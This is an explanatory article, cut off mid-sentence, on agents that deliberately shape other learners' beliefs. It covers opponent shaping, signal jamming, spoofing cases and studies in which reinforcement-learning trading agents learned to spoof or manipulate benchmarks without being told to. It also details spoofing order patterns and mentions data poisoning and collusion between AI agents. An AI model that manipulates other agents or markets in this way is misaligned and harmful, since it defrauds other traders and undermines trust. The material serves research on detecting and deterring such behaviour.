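# AI agents deliberately shaping what other AI agents learn about a shared world

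## What it means to shape another agent's learning

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many agents now work in environments that other programs also observe. Trading algorithms read the same list of offers to buy and sell, recommender systems learn from clicks that other software may have produced, and agents built on language models read pages and messages that other agents wrote. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) includes this indirect contact in its definition of a multi-agent system, in which agents interact either by communicating or by modifying a shared environment. Because each agent's behaviour becomes part of the others' data, an agent can act mainly to influence what another learns.

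### Learners and the fixed world they assume

A learner is an agent that changes its beliefs, memory or policy in response to what it observes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and its reward is the number it tries to maximize over time. Many learners also have a world model, an estimate of how the environment and the agents in it behave. This estimate can be explicit, like a table of how often a rival undercuts a price, or implicit in the weights of a neural network.

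Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, comes from the case of a single agent in a stationary environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each result. A second learner breaks that assumption. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change when another agent updates its policy, even if the first agent's policy and the rules of the environment stay the same. The usual guarantees that a learning algorithm will converge then no longer hold. Designers mostly ignore this problem, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes typical training as myopic, with each agent improving its own policy without considering how its actions will affect what the others learn later.

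Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner. Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of two agents' policies, and V¹ for the total reward agent 1 can expect given both, with each later round discounted by a factor γ below 1. Naive agent 1 climbs the slope of V¹ in its own parameters, in steps of size δ, and treats θ² as a constant:

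$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Nothing in this rule registers that θ² will have moved by the next round, or that agent 1's own conduct helped to move it.

### A definition and a test

A shaper is an agent that chooses actions for their effect on what a learner will come to believe or do. Let φ stand for whatever the learner updates, and s for the state of the environment. The shaper's action a gives the learner something to observe, and the learner's update turns φ into φ′(a). The shaper picks the action that maximises

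$$u(a,s,\varphi) \;+\; \gamma\,V\big(s'(a),\,\varphi'(a)\big)$$

where u is the payoff now and V the value of everything after. Shaping enters through φ′(a), the updated learner.

That suggests testing whether the agent would still take the action if nobody learned from it. In the formula, this means fixing φ′ at φ, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the best action changes. An action chosen through ordinary planning remains the best one, because the formula still includes its effect on the world, s′(a). For example, a firm that builds a warehouse for next year's sales would build it whether or not its rival learned anything from the construction.

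Antitrust economists use a similar counterfactual. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan define a predatory price as one that maximises profit only because of its exclusionary or other anticompetitive effects. They concede that courts cannot apply this definition directly and must rely on measures such as cost and market structure. With software, an experimenter can often test the counterfactual directly by freezing the learner and running the episode again. But a trained agent may keep up an old habit against a frozen learner, so a cleaner comparison is with a twin trained from the start among agents that never update. Neither comparison reveals a motive to shape learning if the action with the highest immediate reward also teaches the most useful lesson, because the agent would choose that action either way.

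### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small example is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these numbers, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. So in a single round each player does best to defect, and both get −2 when they could each have had −1. Repeating the game makes a better outcome possible, but naive learners tend not to find it. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners settled into mutual defection, at about −2 a round.

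Suppose that the column player is a learner, and that one act of cooperation by the row player permanently raises its probability of cooperating by 10 percentage points. This gains the row player 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in every later round. With γ at 0.9, the later rounds together are worth 9 times as much as one present round, so the row player gives up 1 now for a discounted gain of 1.8. If the column player could not learn, the row player would still give up the 1 but gain nothing later. By the test, this cooperation is therefore shaping. The definition doesn't require deceit or harm, and here the learner ends up better off, since it receives 2 immediately and gives up only 0.9 later.

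### Signal jamming

*A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models a less friendly case from economics. A firm that has just entered a market does not know how profitable it will be there, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm, the incumbent, cuts its prices to interfere with that inference. In earlier theories, the incumbent sent a message about itself, for instance that it was tough. In this model, everyone already knows what the incumbent is like, and the incumbent distorts the entrant's estimate of its own prospects.

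Bolton and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a numerical example. An entrant thinks demand for its product is high with probability 0.3 and low with probability 0.7. High demand would bring 50,000 dollars in operating profit, and low demand would bring 10,000. Production facilities have an unrecoverable cost of 30,000. Without further information the entrant stays out, because its expected operating profit is only 22,000. A trial in a test market costs 5,000 and is just worth buying. An entrant that learned the true demand would enter only if it was high, which gives a 0.3 chance of gaining 20,000 after the cost of the facilities, or 6,000 on average.

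The incumbent could secretly cut its price in the test market, at a cost c, so that the entrant's sales look poor whatever the real demand. If the entrant takes the result at face value, the cut changes its decision only when demand is high. Keeping the entrant out is worth g to the incumbent, so the cut pays when c is below 0.3g. If g were 40,000, any cut costing less than 12,000 would be worth making.

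A shrewder entrant expects the cut and so learns nothing from poor sales. It still weighs 22,000 against 30,000 and stays out. The cut has deprived it of the information that would have brought it in, without giving it a false belief. An entrant that foresaw this would not pay for the trial. The incumbent has to keep cutting, because a trial without the cut would sometimes go well.

If the entrant is instead optimistic enough to enter with no information, then in equilibrium the incumbent jams some of the time and the entrant gives up some of the time. The incumbent can't gain by always jamming, because the entrant would ignore the poor results and enter anyway. But if the incumbent never jammed, the entrant would trust the results, and the incumbent would then gain by jamming. So a learner that understands the game can avoid being systematically fooled and still do worse than it would have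 with clean data.

The price cut can work even if the entrant knows about it. Bolton and colleagues point out that the entrant then knows the test is abnormal but cannot work out what a normal one would have shown. They reserve the term "signal jamming" for this open version and call the secret one "test-market predation."

*Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) models an incumbent that knows the true size of its market and a potential rival that sees only the incumbent's revenue. An incumbent in a large market can hold its revenue down to the level of a small one, giving up some profit now to keep its monopoly later. This is worthwhile if the monopoly is valuable enough. But if small markets are too rare for modest revenue to convince the rival to stay out, and monopoly is very valuable, an incumbent whose market really is small may cut its revenue even further, to a level that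 no firm in a large market would accept. It then sacrifices profit to make the rival believe, correctly, that the market is small. Both sacrifices count as shaping by the test above, and an outsider would see only a firm earning less than it could in either case.

A firm has more reason to jam a rival's learning when the rival has more left to learn and when future profits matter more. *Jamming a rival's learning* (1995) finds that a firm wants to jam more the more uncertain it believes its rival to be. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, a laboratory experiment with three discount factors, found more jamming when the future counted for more. It also found that entrants stayed out by mistake when nobody had jammed them, so a learner's error does not by itself show that another agent shaped its learning. *Bayesian Signaling and Entry Decisions under Uncertain Market Conditions* (2026) applies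 the same idea to an incumbent that sets its advertising by considering what a hesitant entrant will infer from it.

### Channels and speeds

A shaper can reach a learner through false signals, altered payoffs or planted data. A false signal is an action whose usual meaning is untrue in this case, such as a buy order the trader intends to cancel (spoofing). Altering payoffs means changing what the learner earns from its choices, as the cooperating player did above; the learner reads its rewards correctly and adapts to them. Planting data means putting records or text where the learner will later collect them, such as fake clicks or a doctored web page. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and it doesn't require the two agents to interact directly.

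The channels can overlap, with one action changing both a learner's payoffs and its beliefs. For example, a rival's secret discount causes an entrant real losses, and those losses mislead it about demand. The right remedy depends on what mistake, if any, the learner is making. Seeing the rival's true prices would give the entrant some protection, but a player facing real rewards for cooperating has made no mistake to correct.

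How fast the learner changes matters as much as the channel. The fastest change is a belief update within an episode, as when an agent revises its estimate of demand after a few sales, or a language model adapts to the current conversation without changing its weights (in-context learning). Weight updates are slower. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), naive language-model agents played 20-round games and updated their weights after each one. The shaper updated its own weights only after seeing several of its opponent's updates, so its training could take into account how its play had changed the opponent. Retraining is slowest, because a developer has to gather logs or web text and train a new model on them. The shaper may wait months for any benefit, its contribution competes with everyone else's data, and someone may filter it out. If the contribution does influence the new model,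 it can affect every copy.

### Three senses of "deliberate"

When a firm cuts its prices, a manager has decided to do so. Bolton and colleagues list evidence that would show a firm knowingly pursued a predatory reputation: a corporate plan, publicity for a rival's failure, suppression of facts that would expose a bluff, and, most importantly, repetition across markets. Software may have no plan, and no manager may have thought of the tactic, so "deliberate" has to cover three different situations.

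In the simplest cases, a person designs the strategy and writes the code that places and cancels the orders, and the program carries out that person's intention.

Optimisation can also find a shaping strategy that nobody wrote down. If training rewards an agent for its own payoff over a period long enough to include other agents' updates, behaviour that steers those updates earns more, so it persists. Much of the research on opponent shaping combines this with design. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a term for the effect on the opponent's next update, but they did not program the tit-for-tat that emerged, in which an agent copies the opponent's last move. *AI Finds A Way* describes a later method, M-FOS, that shapes opponents without an explicit model of how they behave. Such shaping is deliberate only in the sense that the behaviour exists because of its effect on the learner.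 The way to check this is to train a twin of the agent among agents that never update and see whether the behaviour still appears.

In the strongest sense, an agent shapes another's learning when it has reasoned its way to that strategy. A language-model agent might write in its working notes that a rival will treat a low bid as evidence of weak demand, and then bid low. The note is good evidence that the agent was deliberately shaping what the rival learned, but it is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can differ from whatever produced its action. The evidence is stronger if the agent also drops the tactic when told that the rival has stopped learning.

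### Neighbouring ideas

Most influence between agents is a side effect of actions taken for other reasons, so it doesn't count as shaping. When a fund buys a million shares because it wants them, the price rises and every algorithm watching revises its estimates, but the fund would have bought the shares even if no algorithm had reacted.

Forecasting how a learner will change and preparing for it is not shaping, because the forecaster treats the change as given. Foerster and colleagues use this distinction to separate their method from an earlier one that predicted the opponent's next update and learned the best response to it. Their agent maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the opponent's next step Δθ², and takes into account that Δθ² depends on its own policy.

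Shaping also differs from tricking a fixed model because it has a lasting effect on the learner. An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output, but it leaves the model unchanged. The distinction is less clear for language-model agents, because a false message that tricks an agent into one wrong answer can also distort many later decisions if the agent saves it to memory.

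Finally, collusion is a joint arrangement that usually harms someone outside it, and Schroeder de Witt treats secret collusion between agents as a threat in its own right. By contrast, one agent can shape another's learning without its cooperation, and the learner may be worse off as a result. Shaping can still lead to a collusive outcome. If a pricing algorithm matches every cut its rival makes, the rival may learn to stop cutting, and customers then pay a high price that the two sellers never agreed on.

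## False orders and traders that learn from the order book

On a financial exchange, a trader can post an order, let others react to it and withdraw it within a second. Most exchanges keep a limit order book, the public list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If a new order matches one already in the book, the exchange completes the trade at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order waits until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The highest waiting offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the best ask. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks.

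Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, give this small example:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 101.00 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

The order for 200 shares raises the number buyers want from 32 to 232, while sellers are offering only 47, so the price looks likely to rise. But the order is a spoof that the trader plans to cancel. It sits one tick below the best bid, so anyone selling would first fill the genuine bids for 3 shares at 101.01. Cancelling doesn't reveal a spoofer, because honest traders cancel orders constantly. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ and that the median order lasts less than a second.

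### One spoof, step by step

In 2013 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Michael Coscia, a US-based trader, $903,176 for manipulating oil futures with a program he had designed. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) gives the timing of one full cycle. Quantities are in lots, the standard contract size.

| Milliseconds | Action by Coscia's program | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bids for 17 lots at 115.86 | Real |
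| 23 | Offers 122 lots at 115.89 | False |
| 122 | Offers 85 lots at 115.88 | False |
| 231 | Offers 54 lots at 115.87 | False |
| 232–234 | Buys the 17 lots at 115.86 | |
| 257–265 | Cancels all three large offers | |
| 294 | Offers 17 lots at 115.88 | Real |
| 316–550 | Bids for 99, 88 and 122 lots at rising prices | False |
| 579 | Sells the 17 lots at 115.88 | |
| 593–609 | Cancels all three large bids | |

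When the cycle began, the cheapest seller wanted 115.88. The 261 lots of false offers made supply look heavy, and sellers accepted 115.86. The program then cancelled the offers and used 309 lots of false bids to find a buyer at 115.88. The cycle took about 0.6 seconds and earned 340 dollars. The program often ran hundreds of cycles in a day.

If another trader accepted even part of a large order, Coscia's program cancelled all the remaining large ones, but it did not do this when the small order was partly filled. This rule shows that he wanted the small orders filled and not the large ones. In Brent crude, the main market he traded, 44.5% of his small orders filled completely, against 0.1% of his large ones. The large orders typically made up 75% of everything on offer within five ticks of the best price. Placing large orders that he meant to cancel made sense only if other traders would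 react to them. By the earlier test the orders are therefore shaping, and the intention behind them was Coscia's rather than the program's.

The FCA concluded that traders using algorithms were the most exposed. It found no significant effect on the overall price of the products, only small, brief movements that Coscia could trade on. He made a net profit of $279,920 in six weeks. At least one significant participant left the exchange during that time because of how his trading affected its algorithms.

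### Sarao and the Flash Crash

The most famous spoofing case is harder to interpret. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. Five years later US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing that had contributed to this "Flash Crash". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, brought the civil case.

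Sarao traded the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders in the book, starting at least three or four price steps above the best ask, and moved them with the market to keep that distance. On the day of the crash, it ran for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes in total and modified its orders over 81,000 times, while other traders bought only 81 lots from it. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book. Sarao admitted all this, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay more than $38 million.

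Sarao also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. Regulators said the imbalance helped drive away willing buyers and sellers, whose absence helped cause the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* quotes the CFTC's expert, finance professor Terence Hendershott, who also argued that the program contributed to the imbalance and that the imbalance contributed to the conditions before the crash. Neither Hendershott's conclusion nor Sarao's admission establishes that the crash would not have happened without Sarao.

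Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined order book data for ten price levels on each side, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the best ask, and on the days they sampled such distant imbalances had almost no relation to later price movements. They support the regulators' original explanation, which attributed the crash to an already unsettled market and a mutual fund company's program that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. New York time. The timing also weakens the case against Sarao. His program's orders left the book at 2:40, and the steep fall began at about 2:42, so the orders could have contributed only through harm they had done to the market before they were withdrawn.

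Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody outside the trading firms knows what information their algorithms used. The data cannot rule out that some algorithms read orders far from the best prices and withdrew because of them. On this evidence, Sarao spoofed the market for years, but the claim that he caused the crash is weak. The dispute is about which part of the order book the other traders were learning from. Coscia put his false orders at or near the best prices, where algorithms were likely to detect them, whereas Sarao's program kept its orders several price steps away.

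### A simulated market with learners in it

An exchange's records don't show how prices would have moved without the false orders. To find out, Wang and colleagues built a simulated market that they could run twice, once with a spoofer and once without. It has a single security with an underlying value r that changes over time:

$$r_t=\max\{0,\ \kappa\bar r+(1-\kappa)\,r_{t-1}+u_t\}$$

Here r̄ is the long-run average, κ is the strength of the pull back towards it and u is a random shock. Each trader arrives at random times, about once every 200 time steps, during a session of 10,000 steps. On arrival, it gets a noisy reading of r and uses it to update its estimate of the final value. It also has private reasons to want more or fewer units, which differ between traders. It withdraws any earlier order and posts a new one to buy or sell one unit, with equal probability of each.

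The traders come in two families. A zero-intelligence trader sets its price by taking its own valuation and adding or subtracting a random margin. It may accept the best available price if that gives it enough of the margin, but it learns nothing from the rest of the book, so false orders there cannot mislead it directly. A heuristic belief learner uses the same private information and also keeps a record of orders from the last few trades. From that record it estimates the chance that an order at price P will lead to a trade. For a seller, the estimate is

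$$f(P)=\frac{TA_{\ge P}+B_{\ge P}}{TA_{\ge P}+B_{\ge P}+RA_{\le P}}$$

TA counts asks that led to a trade at P or higher, B counts bids at P or higher, and RA counts asks at P or lower that found no buyer. TA and B are evidence that someone would pay P, while RA is evidence against it. The seller then picks the price P that maximises (P − c) f(P), where c is the unit's value to the seller.

Suppose a seller values its unit at 100 and is choosing between asking 103 and 104. Its record for 104 holds 3 successful asks, 2 bids and 5 failed asks, so f = (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 5) = 0.50. Its record for 103 holds 4 successful asks, 3 bids and 3 failed asks, so f = 0.70. A spoofer then posts ten false bids at 104 while the best bid is briefly 105. The seller counts these bids as evidence for both prices.

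| Asking price | Estimated chance before | Expected gain before | Estimated chance after | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 2.10 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 104 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2.00 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 3.00 |

The seller calculates correctly, but it asks 104 instead of 103 because ten of the bids in its record were not real offers.

False bids also push up the prices that learning buyers offer. A buyer's estimate has the same form with the roles reversed:

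$$f(P)=\frac{TB_{\le P}+A_{\le P}}{TB_{\le P}+A_{\le P}+RB_{\ge P}}$$

TB counts successful bids at P or lower, A counts asks at P or lower, and RB counts bids that failed at P or higher. A bid that has waited more than 200 steps without a trade counts as a full failure, and a newer one counts as a fraction of a failure. Because the false bids never trade, the learner treats them as evidence that bids at that price fail to trade, and it bids more.

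The spoofer in the simulation keeps a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. Each side of the book normally holds about 12 units with 28 traders, or about 30 with 65, so the false bid is many times larger than all the genuine bids combined.

### What the false bids did

Wang and colleagues studied nine environments, which paired three sizes of shock to the underlying value with three levels of noise in traders' readings of that value. They tested each environment with 28 traders and with 65. Traders could choose from seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning ones. For each setting, the researchers first looked for an equilibrium without a spoofer, meaning a mix of strategies from which no trader could gain by switching. They then fixed that mix and ran 20,000 pairs of sessions, each pair with one spoofed session and one without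 spoofing. Both sessions in a pair had the same arrivals, private values and underlying price path, so any difference came from the learners' reactions to the false bids.

Prices rose in every environment that had learners, and rose more with 28 traders than with 65. When most traders were learners, the distortion tended to grow during the session, because the other learners treated each learner's higher price as evidence. When learners were the minority, the zero-intelligence traders gradually pulled prices back. The effect also faded towards the end of a session, as traders accumulated their own readings of the underlying value.

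Surplus, in the table below, is what traders gain from trading: their net cash plus the final value to them of what they hold.

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in learners' total surplus | −184 | −238 |
| Change in non-learners' total surplus | +19 | +40 |
| Exploiter's profit without false bids | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Exploiter's profit with false bids | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Non-learners gained by selling to learners who overpaid. Their gains offset only a small part of the learners' losses, and the net loss was about 0.9% of the maximum possible gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one.

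The last two rows come from a separate experiment in which the manipulator also traded. This "exploiter" bought one unit when the price was below its long-run average, waited 1,000 steps and sold when the price was above it. This was profitable even without false bids, because prices tend to return to their average. Spoofing during the wait added only about 4 to its profit in either market, although the increase was statistically significant. The learners lost far more than this manipulator gained, though an exploiter holding more units could presumably have gained more.

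### Why traders keep reading the book

To test whether exposure to spoofing would make traders stop learning from the order book, Wang and colleagues let them choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Learning usually became less common, but it rarely disappeared. Learners were part of at least one equilibrium in 16 of the 18 settings without a spoofer and in 14 with one. In the calmest environment with 28 traders, for example, their share fell from 88% or 98%, depending on the equilibrium, to 78%.

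This is because learners gain more from the genuine orders than they lose to the false ones. Each genuine order carries a little of another trader's information about the underlying value, and a trader that ignores the book misses all of it. In the same calm environment, total surplus was about 18,200 with learners and no spoofer, and 18,076 with learners and a spoofer. When the researchers removed the learning strategies, it was 16,929. In two environments with very noisy readings and 65 traders, however, surplus was higher without learning.

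Spoofing remains worthwhile as long as some traders learn from the order book. When others start ignoring the book, the false bids become less effective, which presumably makes learning safer for those who still use it. The market can therefore settle into a state where many traders still read the book and a spoofer still misleads them. Unlike the entrant in the signal-jamming example, which discounted poor sales because it expected interference, these learners take every order at face value. A later section covers Wang and colleagues' tests of more robust learning rules and of an exchange that hides part of its book.

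Several of the model's assumptions favour the spoofer. It reacts infinitely fast, as it did in an earlier version of the model, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017). Ordinary traders post only single units, so they can never get past the genuine order at the best bid to reach the false one before the spoofer moves it. Real spoofers face that risk. Other traders filled 3.5% of Coscia's large Brent orders at least in part, leaving him with lots he did not want. The simulated spoofer also faces no fines. But it follows one simple routine that never adapts, and a cleverer spoofer might do more harm. The equilibria are approximate and hold only for the eleven strategies available, so a trader with a better rule could upset them. The model gives good evidence that learning from the order book creates an opening for spoofing, but its figures for the damage are much less likely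 to carry over to a real exchange.

### Spoofing in real markets

Outside a simulation, researchers have to infer intent from patterns of orders, which is easier when they can tell which account placed each one. *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) used account-level records from the Korea Exchange. It found that some traders placed orders that had little chance of execution but made the book look lopsided, and that these traders earned substantial extra profits. This spoofing depended on how the exchange disclosed orders at the time. It became far less frequent after the exchange changed its disclosure rule, which suggests that the spoofers had been exploiting what others could see.

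*Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors* (Wang, 2019) found that both individuals and institutions profited from spoofing in Taiwan's index futures. False buy orders tended to precede higher prices and false sell orders lower ones, as in the simulation. Trading volume, volatility and the gap between the best bid and ask tended to increase afterwards.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, looked for spoofing in trader-level data on 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. They counted an order as spoofing only if it passed six filters. The filters included requirements that the order be larger than a real order by the same trader on the other side, appear within a second of that order, and disappear within a second of the real order being executed or cancelled. The average stock had 128 such orders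 a day, but the real order traded in only 5 of those cases. The filters probably miss a good deal of spoofing and may still catch some innocent orders.

Traders may choose to spoof on days when a market is already volatile, so a correlation between spoofing and volatility would not prove harm. Brogaard and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced legal action over market manipulation. In the five days after an announcement, spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that also trade in the US, compared with those that trade only in Canada. Using that drop, they estimated that spoofing makes prices more volatile and less accurate and raises trading costs. This is the strongest field evidence of harm, though it assumes that the announcements affected those stocks only by reducing spoofing. If they also made other aggressive traders more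 cautious, the estimate would overstate the harm from spoofing.

The field studies differ on where spoofing is most common. Korean spoofers favoured volatile shares in smaller companies, which fits the simulation result that thin markets are easier to move. In Canada, spoofing increased with company size and trading volume. Brogaard and colleagues point to a theory that could reconcile these findings. Under this theory, spoofers prefer moderately active markets because a false order is too conspicuous in a very quiet market and too small to matter in a very busy one.

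Cryptocurrency exchanges publish detailed order data but usually conceal who placed each order. In *The Impact of Spoofing on Bitcoin Market Microstructure*, John, Li and colleagues studied the Coinbase exchange, where traders can specify amounts down to a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. They used unusual order sizes to follow what was probably one trader's order as it appeared, vanished and came back at a new price. Bitcoin's price tended to rise in minutes with more false bids and fall in minutes with more false offers. The average spread between bid and ask was only slightly wider during spoofing, at 12.22 against 12.01, and the effects on market quality faded quickly.

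Part of the correlation with price could come from how John and colleagues select episodes. They count an episode only if a real order on the other side traded before the last false one disappeared, and a real sell order is more likely to trade when the price is rising anyway.

### A passing belief or a lasting lesson

Wang and colleagues liken spoofing to the adversarial samples described earlier. The comparison fits in that the learners' formula never changes in the simulation. However, a false bid enters their records and can keep influencing their beliefs after the spoofer cancels it, until enough new trades push it out.

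Real trading firms also train models on stored order data. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on cryptocurrency orders to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best prices. They wanted to detect spoofing, but a trading firm could train a similar network to decide when to buy. Its training data would include the false orders unless someone removed them first.

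It is unclear what such a network would learn from false orders. If other traders usually fall for large false bids, the price rises after them, and the network would correctly learn to expect a rise. It would then buy when such bids appeared, which would help keep the pattern going. If false orders became so common that traders stopped reacting, the network would learn to give all large orders less weight, including genuine ones. Aldrich and colleagues found a weak link between distant orders and prices. This could mean that traders had already learned to ignore that part of the book, or that it never held much information.

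The amount of false data also matters. Five hundred cycles of Coscia's program would fill about five minutes of a trading day, whereas Sarao's orders stayed in the order book for hours. None of these studies compared a model trained with the false orders to one trained without them, so the effect on later models is still unmeasured.

There is better evidence that traders change their strategies, as the firm that left Coscia's exchange did. In the simulation, this slower response could reduce total surplus more than the false bids themselves. In one environment with large shocks and 65 traders, about a third of the traders were learners before the spoofer arrived. Once everyone could adjust, the only equilibrium the researchers found had no learners, and total surplus was about 5% lower. When strategies were held fixed, false bids reduced surplus in markets of that size by about 0.5% on average.

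## Whether trading algorithms learn to manipulate on their own

Coscia designed his own spoofing program, and Wang and colleagues scripted the spoofer in their simulated market. But an algorithm that a firm trains only to make money might learn to manipulate the market without being told to. Experiments support that worry to different degrees, depending on what the researchers built in. Some researchers give the algorithm a ready-made spoofing action and test when using it is profitable, while others allow only ordinary buying and selling.

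### Choosing when to use a supplied trick

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds the most assumptions about manipulation into its model. Its trader moves around a small grid whose cells stand for portfolios, and tries to reach the cell with the highest growth. A blocked cell represents an asset that is hard to buy. The trader can take four honest actions, take a manipulative version of each, or do nothing. A manipulative action can move the blocked cell out of the way, so spoofing works by assumption.

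The researchers calculated the best policy from the rules of the grid, so the trader never learned by trading. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, manipulation was among the best choices in most cells, and from one cell it cut the route to the goal from four steps to two. A large enough fine made honest trading the best choice everywhere, but making the manipulation fail half the time, or even nine times in ten, did not. The researchers deliberately picked a grid where manipulation could be optimal, so the result concerns how a trader who already knows how to manipulate responds to incentives.

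In Gu, Wang and colleagues' *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, the spoofer uses reinforcement learning only to set the price of the one unit it offers for sale. It always posts the same large false bid as in Wang and colleagues' simulation. The market also resembles that simulation, with 12 heuristic belief learners, who use the order book to estimate their chances of trading, and 12 traders who ignore the order book.

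The researchers varied liquidity (how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price) by changing the offers of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The learned strategy earned more than the earlier fixed one and harmed other traders more. But in liquid markets, spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful, and the spoofer accepted smaller gains and behaved more like an ordinary trader. How often the spoofer could act also mattered more in these markets, because a slow spoofer is more likely to have its false bid filled.

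Gu and colleagues also cite work by Shearer and colleagues, who used a similar simulator. Trading algorithms whose only goal was profit learned to manipulate a benchmark, a reference price used to value other contracts.

### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trains a trading agent without giving it any action labelled as manipulative. The agent can buy at the going price, post bids slightly below the best bid, cancel them, replace them at current prices, sell its stock or do nothing. Its reward is the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The simulated market contains 1,000 traders who rely on their own valuations and ten fast ones who predict short-term price movements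 from the order book.

After ten simulated days of training, the learner's orders closely resembled those of a spoofer that Byrd had written by hand. The table compares this learner with a restricted learner, which could not post or cancel waiting bids, and with two guided learners that Byrd trained to avoid spoofing. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much a trader's orders look like spoofing. The last column gives an average that excludes the fastest order-book trader.

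| Learner | Spoofing score | Learner's daily profit | Daily loss per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided through its rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided through its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Together, the ten order-book traders lost about $7 million a day to the unrestricted learner's spoofing. The learner gained less than 1% of this, and the rest went to the 1,000 other traders. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the victims also lost far more than the manipulator gained.

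Byrd gave the learner the actions it needed to spoof. He fixed the size of its waiting bids and included an action that replaces them at current prices, which lets a spoofer keep a false bid near the market without letting it trade. Byrd had also checked with a hand-written policy that these actions could produce profitable spoofing. The learner found for itself the sequence of actions and that it earned more than honest trading.

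To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of 20 order actions, some of them produced by the hand-written spoofer. The network considers only what type each action is and whether it concerns buying or selling. Its output is the score in the table, Θ. One guided learner has its reward r for a profitable sale reduced to

$$r'=r\,(1-\Theta)$$

so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. The other keeps its full rewards, but the recogniser scores each possible next action and shifts the learner's choices away from those that look like spoofing.

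Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof. But the order-book traders still lost almost 50 times as much beside a guided learner as beside the restricted one, so it is risky to accept that conclusion from the score alone. The guided learners may have found ways to mislead these traders that were new to the recogniser. Byrd defines spoofing as a high score and acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the recogniser detects.

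### When spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd tested one kind of learner in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked when spoofing is a market maker's best strategy. When it is, any algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof.

A market maker earns the gap between its buying and selling prices, but it risks being left with stock whose price may fall. At each step its reward is

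$$u = Y-\alpha q^2$$

where Y is the change in its wealth, q is its inventory after the step, and α measures how much it dislikes inventory risk. The algorithm sees its own inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Buy-heavy means that more than two-thirds of the volume at the best prices is on the buying side. The algorithm can trade immediately, post an order for one unit, or post a large order that it withdraws before the next step. None of these is manipulative alone. Spoofing occurs when a large bid comes just before an offer to sell, or a large offer just before a bid.

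Let pᵃ be the chance that an offer to sell at the best price fills before the next step, and pᵇ the same chance for a bid. The main conditions are

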